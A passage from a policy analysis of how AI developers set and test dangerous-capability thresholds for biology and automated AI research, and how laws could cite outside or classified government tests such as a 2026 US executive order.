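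Developers do not need this much evidence for every model. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, which developers may run in order, starting with the one that takes the fewest resources. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, it can be judged safe too. Otherwise, a bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has the particular skills that novices lack. If it can supply all of them, developers run a threat simulation, in which people attempt a large part of a harmless version of the attack, with and without the model.

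Developers keep improving a model after they test it, so they also need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If the company tested again after every fourfold increase, a model that had just cleared the buffer would still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold at the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because it did not think anyone could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer.

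Developers now maintain a margin mainly by applying safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's higher biology threshold, which covers new kinds of weapon, but still restricted access to some of the model's research biology abilities. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes adding warning levels between the two thresholds, each tied to how far a model has reduced the bottlenecks, so that such decisions are less improvised.

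People make the final decision. For Claude Opus 4.5, one team at Anthropic ran the tests and wrote a report, a second team criticized it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, made the decision. The same two people also make the final decisions on the company's periodic risk reports. The board and the trust that helps oversee the company receive those reports, but they must approve one only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks from other developers.

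### The same idea at three companies

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for the same risk. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
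| Effect required | "Significantly help" with a weapon of catastrophic potential | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Name for the test score that prompts concern | Benchmark of notable capability | Indicator threshold | Alert threshold |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance councils |

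The developers' definitions are similar but imply different comparisons. OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Suppose that 4 novices in 100 could complete a harmless stand-in task with the tools of 2021, 8 could with today's internet, and 10 could with both today's internet and the new model. The success rate with the model is 2.5 times the 2021 rate but only 1.25 times the rate with today's internet, an increase that a company might reasonably call insignificant. Anthropic sets no comparison date for novices, although for new kinds of weapon it suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's definition depends on expected harm, so its assessors must also estimate how many people would try and how much damage a success would do.

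The companies' tests differ too, even when they draw on the same material. Anthropic compares scores on the Virology Capabilities Test with the average expert's. In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google DeepMind used a version with one right answer per question, while the original asks for every true statement in a list. With five statements, a guesser has a 20 percent chance of picking the one right answer but only about a 3 percent chance of picking the exact set of true statements, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

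OpenAI built its own test for the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. Scientists wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used, with three questions on each about what had gone wrong. Twelve experts with doctorates answered the questions, and OpenAI set its indicator threshold at 36.4 percent, the score of the 80th-percentile expert. If it had used the average expert's score, as Anthropic does for virology, the threshold would presumably have been lower.

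The companies also handle refusals differently. OpenAI counted them as successes for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran most of its biology tests for the novice threshold on an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards, though that version still occasionally refused.

Despite these differences, OpenAI and Anthropic both applied safeguards in 2025 once their tests could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the novice threshold, without waiting for proof that novices had benefited. OpenAI did so as a precaution when it released ChatGPT agent that July, though it had no definite evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

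### Passing the tests but not the threshold

Since Anthropic already presumes that its best models can help novices, its hardest judgements now concern new kinds of weapon. A model crosses the threshold for these weapons if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. According to the policy's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes, there might be hundreds of such specialists in the world, and the weapon's consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19.

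Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, helped Anthropic with two automated tests. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Dyno has given this task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. Anthropic set its lower mark at the 75th percentile of this group and its higher mark at the group's best result. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower mark on both prediction and design, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat every human. It also passed the mark on the second test, which asks whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble correctly.

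Anthropic nevertheless decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because of what people observed when working with it. Specialists rated its help from 0 to 4, where 3 was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist and 4 a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. Reviewers complained that it made overconfident plans, made errors that only an expert would catch, and rarely produced new ideas.

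A group exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This suggests that the model supplied much of the missing expertise, at least for this task.

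Anthropic calls the automated tests necessary but not sufficient for a verdict on models this capable. That is probably right, but it means outsiders cannot point to a score that would have changed the decision. Mowshowitz (2026) raised this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* about the next model, which Anthropic released in November. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what higher number would have reversed it. A score of 4, the top of the four-point scale, comes closest to a criterion set in advance because its wording resembles the threshold's, but a usable rule would also have to specify how many experts must award it.

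### A trial with 153 novices

Question sets and expert ratings don't show what a novice could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either mid-2025 AI models or the internet alone. The participants then attempted tasks in a real laboratory that together imitated the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

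Four people with AI models completed the core sequence (about 5 percent), compared with five people without them (nearly 7 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and came closest to a clear advantage in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group.

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a sizeable benefit. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with a completion rate anywhere from 9 percentage points lower with the models to 6 points higher, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. Hong and colleagues' own pooled estimate was that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A drafter could not determine from these results whether the help was "significant".

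Results on question sets had been much more alarming. That April, OpenAI's o3 had scored about 44 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, twice the experts' average. Novices may not have known what to ask, or may have been unable to physically carry out what the model described. Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 support the first explanation. Staff with scientific training found they had to rely on their own expertise to ask useful questions, and users who did not know how to challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward.

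A trial is also slow and expensive. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggested limiting a benchmark to $1,000 per run and three days of one person's time. Paying 153 volunteers $25 an hour for 50 hours each in the laboratory would come to about $190,000, though the hours and pay rate here are invented. Hong and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2025 and published it the following February. Anthropic took about two months to go from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, so on that timetable the model tested would be several releases old by publication. A company could shorten the delay by not waiting to write a paper, but it would still need to recruit volunteers and run the laboratory work.

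Companies have also run trials on paper, which are quicker than trials at the bench but leave out the manual work on which novices may be most likely to fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an expert trial in which participants wrote laboratory protocols. Those who used the model scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those who had used earlier models, but the remaining errors would have made the protocols fail. Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios.

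A large gain in a laboratory trial would be strong evidence that a model had crossed the novice threshold. A trial that finds no gain is weak evidence about the next model, or about people more determined than paid volunteers. Question sets are better suited to showing that a model has not crossed the threshold, because a developer can run them on every version and a low score can be enough to clear one. It makes sense to use them to decide which models need a trial, as the Frontier Model Forum's sequence does.

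### When the benchmarks run out

That sequence works only while some models still fail the question sets. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 scored too high for Anthropic to easily rule out that it had reached the company's next threshold for automated AI research. To meet that threshold, a model had to be able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users, and none thought it could.

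A survey can cover skills that short tasks miss, such as working with colleagues for weeks without losing track of the work. But this one had only 18 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample of heavy users, a count of zero would be compatible with as many as 15 percent of such users thinking otherwise. The respondents also worked for the company whose duties depended on the answer.

Staff may also misjudge how much a model helps them. Anthropic's technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this productivity gain less than doubled its overall rate of progress. The research group METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high.

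By September 2026, Anthropic no longer ran its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It has built a harder test, CoBench, from its own records. A model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic believes a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. CoBench is almost a named benchmark with a cut-off score, but nobody outside the company can run it because it uses the company's private records.

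### Using an index to look for a change of pace

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the useful life of a typical benchmark at one to three years. The group's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its usual form, the method assumes that

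expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. With a equal to 1, a gain of one unit of capability would raise that score to 73 percent. For a model already four units above the difficulty, the same gain would raise the score from 98.2 to 99.3 percent, which a few badly written questions could hide. The index can therefore follow the strongest models on hard benchmarks and the weaker ones on easy benchmarks, and connect the two through models that have taken both. Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, by contrast, needs every model's score on every benchmark.

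*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, suggests using it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress, including any that might come from AI systems doing AI research. Anthropic does this with its own version of the index. Under its policy, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires as much progress in one year as the company would expect in two, and a plausible case that automation explains much of the difference.

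Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores of its best models before Mythos Preview and measures how far newer models lie above it. On a scale that sets Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, Opus 5 scored 160.73 and Mythos 5 scored 159.46. All three lay above the line by a similar margin, so Anthropic inferred that Mythos Preview had produced a single jump, after which progress continued at about the earlier pace.

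If the pace of improvement doubled, it would take a while to show up in the index. The rise from 130 to 162 took 27 months, or about 14 points a year. Four months at twice that pace would add just under 5 extra points, and the 95 percent interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 3.8 points below its score to 7 above. Comparisons between models are probably somewhat more precise than those intervals suggest, since some benchmark errors affect every model alike. But Anthropic scored Mythos 5.1 on 46 benchmarks and Mythos 5 on 97, so part of any difference between them may come from the choice of tests.

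The index also does not show why the pace changes, since more staff or computing power could produce the same rise as automation. Anthropic therefore relies on internal measures for that part of the condition and withholds many of them from the public. A combined score does not fully cover skills that few benchmarks measure. METR found Mythos 5.1 better than public models across a small set of research tests, but still below expert level on those that required the most judgement.

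### Changing the tests and changing the threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified some of its tests in advance. The company later replaced a set of placeholder tasks for autonomy with tests it considered better, then found that the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. In October 2024 it changed the policy to require a general case that a model is far enough from each threshold, explaining that its "most accurate tests change frequently enough" to make advance board approval impractical. The 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind similarly contain the thresholds but leave the triggering scores to the teams that run the tests.

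Changes to Anthropic's policy need the board's approval and appear in a public log, while changes to its tests appear in system cards, where readers have to look for them. Anthropic reported one such change well in the September 2026 card. It had updated its virology test to suit newer models, and it published two older models' scores on both versions. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new, while Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59, so the update reversed their order. Both remained far above the cut-off of 0.221, and Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful. In the same card, it announced that it would retire the DNA screening test because it doubted that a good score meant the designs would work.

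Anthropic's higher biology threshold changed between November 2025 and September 2026, but the company was using the same three automated tests for novices on both dates. In November 2025, the threshold concerned whether a model could raise a second-tier state's weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. By September 2026, it concerned scarce specialists, in wording last revised in May. Supporters of open wording expect the opposite, that the threshold will outlast the tests.

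The research threshold changed as well, in April and again in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on each of the two revised thresholds. Under the July revision, a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools speed up research but other causes slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. The earlier wording had left this case open. Anthropic remarked in its log that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July definition is easier to check against an index of overall progress, but it would not count a large contribution from AI that offset a slowdown elsewhere.

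## Referring to outside technical standards and keeping them current

Anthropic chooses its own tests, so it can replace one as soon as it stops being useful. Few legislators would give a regulated firm that freedom. They could instead write the duty into a statute and cite a test maintained by an outside body, such as a standards organization or a government laboratory. A statute might require extra security for any model that gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, and treat a high enough score under that body's protocol as proof of serious help. Firms would then have a published threshold to plan around, and legislators would not have to amend the statute every time the test became too easy for new models.

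### One edition or the current one

American federal agencies have long used incorporation by reference, which gives an outside document legal force by citing it in a regulation instead of reprinting it. The Office of the Federal Register (2023), which publishes federal regulations, explains that agencies can meet their duty to publish rules by referring to material already published elsewhere. Its *IBR Handbook* (2018) recommends the practice as a way to rely as much as possible on "voluntary consensus standards", written by private bodies such as ASTM International, and as little as possible on standards unique to the government.

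The Director of the Federal Register must approve each incorporation by reference. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the agency must state the document's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number. It must also tell readers that the document is a requirement and where they can get a copy. Approval covers only the named edition: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). To adopt a later edition, an agency must publish notice of the change, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022).

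When a law cites a fixed version of an outside standard, everyone can see which text binds them, and the outside body cannot change anyone's duties by revising it. But the cited text becomes outdated. Suppose, with invented figures, that models become too capable for a cited AI test to measure. The outside body takes 12 months to publish a replacement, which stays useful for 24 months after publication. If the agency takes 18 months to adopt it, the replacement is useful for only 6 months as law before it too needs replacing.

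A moving citation refers to whatever edition of a standard is current, so a new edition takes legal effect the day the outside body publishes it. This means the outside body is making law. If it lowered the score that triggers regulation from 60 percent to 50, some developers would have new legal duties that day, even though no official had proposed the change or invited comments on it. A committee with members from companies just above the threshold might raise it instead. If the outside body is private, American constitutional law may also limit how much authority a legislature can give it.

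Congress chose a compromise for toys in a 2008 statute that made ASTM's toy safety standard mandatory. When ASTM revises the standard, the new edition becomes law 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission finds within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. The table shows how the three approaches would apply to the invented AI test.

| Citation | When a new edition takes effect | Months with a useful test, out of every 36 |
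|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18 months after publication | 6 |
| Moving, with a 180-day wait and a veto | 6 months after publication | 18 |
| Moving | On publication | 24 |

The compromise avoids most of the delay and keeps an official responsible for the result. It would be harder to run for AI than for toys, because the regulator would need staff who could judge within 90 days whether a new test of dangerous capabilities was better than the old one.

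### State laws that cite NIST

The approval rules for incorporation by reference apply to federal agencies, so state legislatures can cite the current edition of a standard. Two have cited NIST guidance this way. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI systems.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It required a company using such a system to have a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of ISO/IEC 42001, an international technical standard, or the "latest version" of NIST's framework. The company could also use another recognized framework that was at least as strict, or one that the attorney general designated. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado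 AI Act* (2026) describes such a programme as a way for a company to demonstrate the law's required "reasonable care". The legislature specified the latest version only for NIST's document, so a court might have had to decide whether a later edition of the ISO standard counted.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a "living document" that NIST is now revising. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A federal administration could have changed the guidance by which Colorado judged efforts to prevent discrimination, without a vote in Colorado. The effect would probably have been limited, because companies would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

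Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI Act on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by x.AI delays it. The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires notices to consumers, record keeping and a chance for human review, and cites no outside framework. But the change is weak evidence against moving citations, because the legislature dropped the duty that the citation supported, which was to have a risk management programme, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains.

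Texas still has a defence tied to outside standards. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits, among other things, developing AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm or crime. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognized framework. The defence is valuable, since a violation that the company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. But a bad revision by NIST would do limited harm in Texas, because a company could follow a different recognized framework or rely on a separate defence for violations it finds through testing, including red-teaming.

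A moving citation can also become ambiguous if the publisher changes the document's title. In November 2026 NIST issued the draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) as a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report, using the federal government's new name for AI. If NIST renamed the profile in the same way, a Texas court might have to decide whether the renamed document was the most recent version of the one in the statute. The court would probably decide that it was, just as Virginia's officials continued as before after NIST renamed its face recognition test.

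Neither state set a capability threshold by citing an outside standard that updates automatically. NIST's framework helps a company organize its work and has no pass mark, so a revision cannot bring a model within the law. Virginia's facial recognition law is a closer precedent because it combined a fixed score of 98 percent with a test that NIST could change.

NIST may soon offer more that laws could cite. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. As with any private test, developers will be unable to check their own scores if NIST doesn't release the data.

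### The European route

EU legislators usually put the essential requirements in the law and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, the process has five steps:

1. The European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025.
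2. A joint committee of the two organizations drafts the text, and the national bodies comment and vote on it.
3. The Commission assesses whether the result satisfies the request and the law.
4. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. A company that follows the technical standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, although they can still show that it does not.

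Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to prove that their method is good enough. The Official Journal normally cites a dated edition of a standard, so a revision by CEN and CENELEC doesn't carry the presumption of conformity until the Commission has accepted it. This gives the Commission a check that Texas and Colorado lacked.

The same route is open for the most capable general-purpose models, because the AI Act allows harmonised standards to cover their providers' duties, including evaluating the models for systemic risk. Until such standards exist, companies can rely on the Code of Practice, which offers weaker protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the Act, notes that codes of practice have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard on how to test for dangerous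 capabilities would give developers a more dependable way to show compliance, and would leave officials less room to reject an outdated test.

The first use of this route for AI went badly because the technical standards were late. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or built into regulated products, were due to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) attributed problems that could jeopardize these duties to "a lack of harmonised standards" and other delays. It proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support.

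Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, December 2, 2027 for the first group and August 2, 2028 for the second. They postponed the duties by 16 and 12 months, partly because the standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

Legally, the duties could have started on time, because the Act already contained them and the technical standards were always optional. But legislators concluded that compliance without the standards would cost too much. The drafting committee therefore had considerable influence over when the duties would start, though nobody had formally given it that power. Under the Commission's proposal, the committee's progress would have helped set the date directly. The fixed dates avoid that, but if the standards are late again, companies could have to comply without them.

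EU law also limits what legislators can delegate to the Commission itself. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, they can let the Commission change a law through delegated acts, but only its "non-essential elements". Article 51 of the AI Act gives the Commission this power over the compute threshold and over benchmarks and indicators. The Commission could therefore adopt a formula like Hobbhahn and colleagues' and replace its benchmarks later, but it could not use a delegated act to drop systemic risk from the Act or to create a wholly different ground for regulating models. This restriction suits a statute that describes the capability in words and leaves the tests to be updated.

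### Who can read the cited text?

Standards bodies often sell their documents and claim copyright in them, so people may have to pay to read a text that binds them. U.S. law requires material that an agency incorporates by reference to be "reasonably available". Petitioners asked the government to define that phrase. In its response, *Incorporation by Reference* (2014), the Office of the Federal Register declined to require free access. Agencies must instead explain in each rule how people can obtain the document.

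Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that posts legal materials online, has litigated this question in the United States and Europe. ASTM and other standards bodies sued it in the United States for posting their documents. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of technical standards that were part of the law was fair use. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

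Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower court agreed. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the four texts.

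Publishing a toy safety standard costs the standards body sales but does not weaken the test, because a toy maker can only prepare for a choking test by making a toy that passes it. Publishing an AI test may ruin it, because developers could train on any questions in the cited document as soon as someone posted it. Neither court had to consider a test that stops working once people can read it.

Drafters can reduce the problem by separating the method from the questions. A public technical standard would set the number of attempts, the tools, the treatment of refusals and the score. A testing body would keep the questions secret and replace them as needed. China's technical standard for chatbots has a similar division, although there the developers write the questions. The secret questions would still affect who has which duties, and a company that fails will want to know whether they were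 fair, so the law would need a way for an independent expert to inspect them.

### How long does an update take?

Recent experience with AI casts some doubt on what supporters of outside technical standards usually assume, that experts can revise a document faster than politicians can amend a law.

| Instrument | What an update involves | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A vote of the legislature | New York amended its RAISE Act 3 months after the governor signed it; the EU's amendments took 7 months from proposal to Parliament's vote |
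| US agency rule | A proposal, public comments and a final rule | Several months to several years |
| EU delegated act | A Commission decision, then time for Parliament or the Council to object | Normally 3 months for objections, which either can extend by 3, on top of drafting |
| European harmonised standard | Request, drafting, votes, assessment and publication | For high-risk AI, unfinished 3 years after the request |

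The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC were starting from nothing on an unfamiliar subject, whereas New York was mostly copying California's definition. Revising an existing standard should be quicker than writing a first edition, but NIST is still working on the first revision of the framework it published in January 2023. Benchmarks can become useless within a year, so a committee that takes two or three years to agree on each edition will usually be late, whether the law cites a fixed edition or the latest one.

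Regulators also might not use their power to act quickly. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, but the original figure was still in place in July 2026.

Some outside bodies, such as Artificial Analysis, are much faster than consensus committees. A government laboratory that runs its own test, as NIST does for face recognition, can replace the images without a vote of national delegations. These bodies are fast partly because they consult fewer people, which is a weakness when their test determines a firm's legal duties. For a capability threshold, a single laboratory that publishes its method and is subject to a regulator's veto looks more promising than a consensus committee. A committee might do better with subjects that change slowly, such as record keeping.

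### Supercomputers and the wrong number

The supercomputer export controls of the 1990s show how a technical limit becomes outdated when legislators control its replacement. Officials set the limit in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 an American company could export a machine rated up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times as high, a doubling every 15 months on average.

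Congress had slowed the updates with a 1997 law that required the president to report each new limit to Congress and wait 180 days before it took effect. If computer speeds rose at the same rate as the limit, computers became almost a third faster during the wait. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days, which reduced that increase to about a tenth.

A faster procedure could keep the MTOPS limit current, but it could not fix the flaws in the measure itself. Buyers were learning to link many ordinary computers into a cluster that could do a supercomputer's work, even though no single machine came near the limit. MTOPS was also a poor predictor of how a machine would perform on the scientific problems that worried officials. In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts only high-precision calculations and weights them by processor type.

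A citation to the current edition of a particular benchmark would have the same weakness. The maintainer could fix bad questions or adjust the score, but if the benchmark stopped measuring the danger, the legislature would have to name another. Drafters could avoid this by citing whichever test the outside body chooses, for example "the test that the institute currently designates for measuring help to novices". The institute could then replace a question set with a laboratory trial without a change in the law. This would give the institute more power than any of the AI laws described here give to an outside body, so a published method and a regulator's veto would be even more important.

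## A classified government test: the 2026 US executive order

An institute that could choose its own test would have considerable power, even if it had to publish its method. In June 2026 the US government let the National Security Agency (NSA) make a similar choice and keep the test secret. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect government networks.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It directs several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination and must consult the National Cyber Director and other officials.

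The same agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating company can ask whether a model it is still developing would be covered. If so, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners.

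The order also states that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce against the government in court.

### A precise test that the firm cannot see

The named tests that Virginia and China adopted made their rules more specific for everyone. Under the executive order, the NSA can use exact questions and an exact score, while the company knows only the phrase "covered frontier model". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework describes such a model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". On the earlier scale of five levels of precision, the NSA has the narrowest version of the rule and the company has something close to the broadest.

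A test can also be only partly secret. Hobbhahn and colleagues, for instance, suggested that an EU regulator might use a published formula with hidden test sets. The order keeps much more of its test secret.

| | Published test | Public method, secret questions | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Public | Secret | Secret |
| Method | Public | Public | Secret |
| Triggering score | Public | Public | Secret |
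| The firm's result | The firm can calculate it | The testing body reports it | The government shares it "as appropriate" |

The main advantage of a classified test is that developers don't see the questions, so the answers are much less likely to leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified's did. The NSA can also replace a task or change the threshold without a public consultation, so its test could keep up with new models better than a regulation could.

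This protection depends on where the test runs. If officials sent their questions to a model on the company's servers, the questions could end up in the company's logs. Axios reports that during the 30-day review the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed records of who used them. If the NSA also uses these arrangements when it decides whether a model is covered, they would help keep the questions secret.

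The threshold itself may be harder to hide. Suppose a company has its own hacking test, scored from 0 to 100, which ranks models in the same order as the classified one. If the company asks about a model that scores 50 and learns that the model is not covered, the threshold must be higher than 50. Each further well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so after five answers the company knows the threshold to within about 3 points. Real tests would not match so neatly, so the estimate would be rougher. Still, the answers that give a company some notice of whether its models are covered also show it how far to hold a model back to avoid coverage.

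### What secrecy costs

A company cannot tell whether its next model will be covered until it asks and gets an answer, and the order sets no deadline for answering. Companies would want to know early, because a full 30-day review would take up about half of the two months between Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. American law generally requires fair notice before the government punishes anyone, but the order attaches no penalty to being covered.

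Outsiders cannot check the test either. Suppose mistakes made 16 of 100 classified tasks impossible, about the share of flawed tasks that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved every other task would score 84, so no model could reach a threshold of 85. Only people with security clearances could discover the problem. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objects that most staff at AI companies have no clearance, and that they and the public have a right to know how the system works.

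The order also reduced what the public learns from unclassified testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order.

If the NSA wrongly designates a model, the order gives the developer no right to appeal, see the evidence, or have someone else repeat the test. The developer's remedy is to decline to take part, so the fairness of the arrangement depends heavily on whether companies can really refuse.

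### The government's reasons

The order does not explain why the benchmarks have to be classified. The most likely reason is that a good set of hacking tasks would show foreign governments which attacks American officials take most seriously, and might include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross cited national security when he stopped the testing unit's public reports.

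These reasons apply much better to the questions than to the framework, which covers matters such as the length of the review and the choice of trusted partners. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. A White House official defended withholding the framework more bluntly, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the text, points out that the government had already shown the framework to private companies.

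The administration finished the framework around its August 1 deadline and presented it to invited companies on August 4. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries that companies not invited might stay out of the reviews because they knew too little about them. The scheme is voluntary, so it works only if developers take part.

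Protect Democracy sued on September 1 for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that almost everything of substance was redacted. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the open questions.

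### Who checks the NSA?

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, AI security specialists Rosen and O'Brien call the order an important step towards a more systematic approach. But their colleague Theo Bearman notes that the benchmarking is entirely internal to the government, and doubts that official evaluators alone can keep up with the number of new models. Bearman would let qualified outsiders test the models too.

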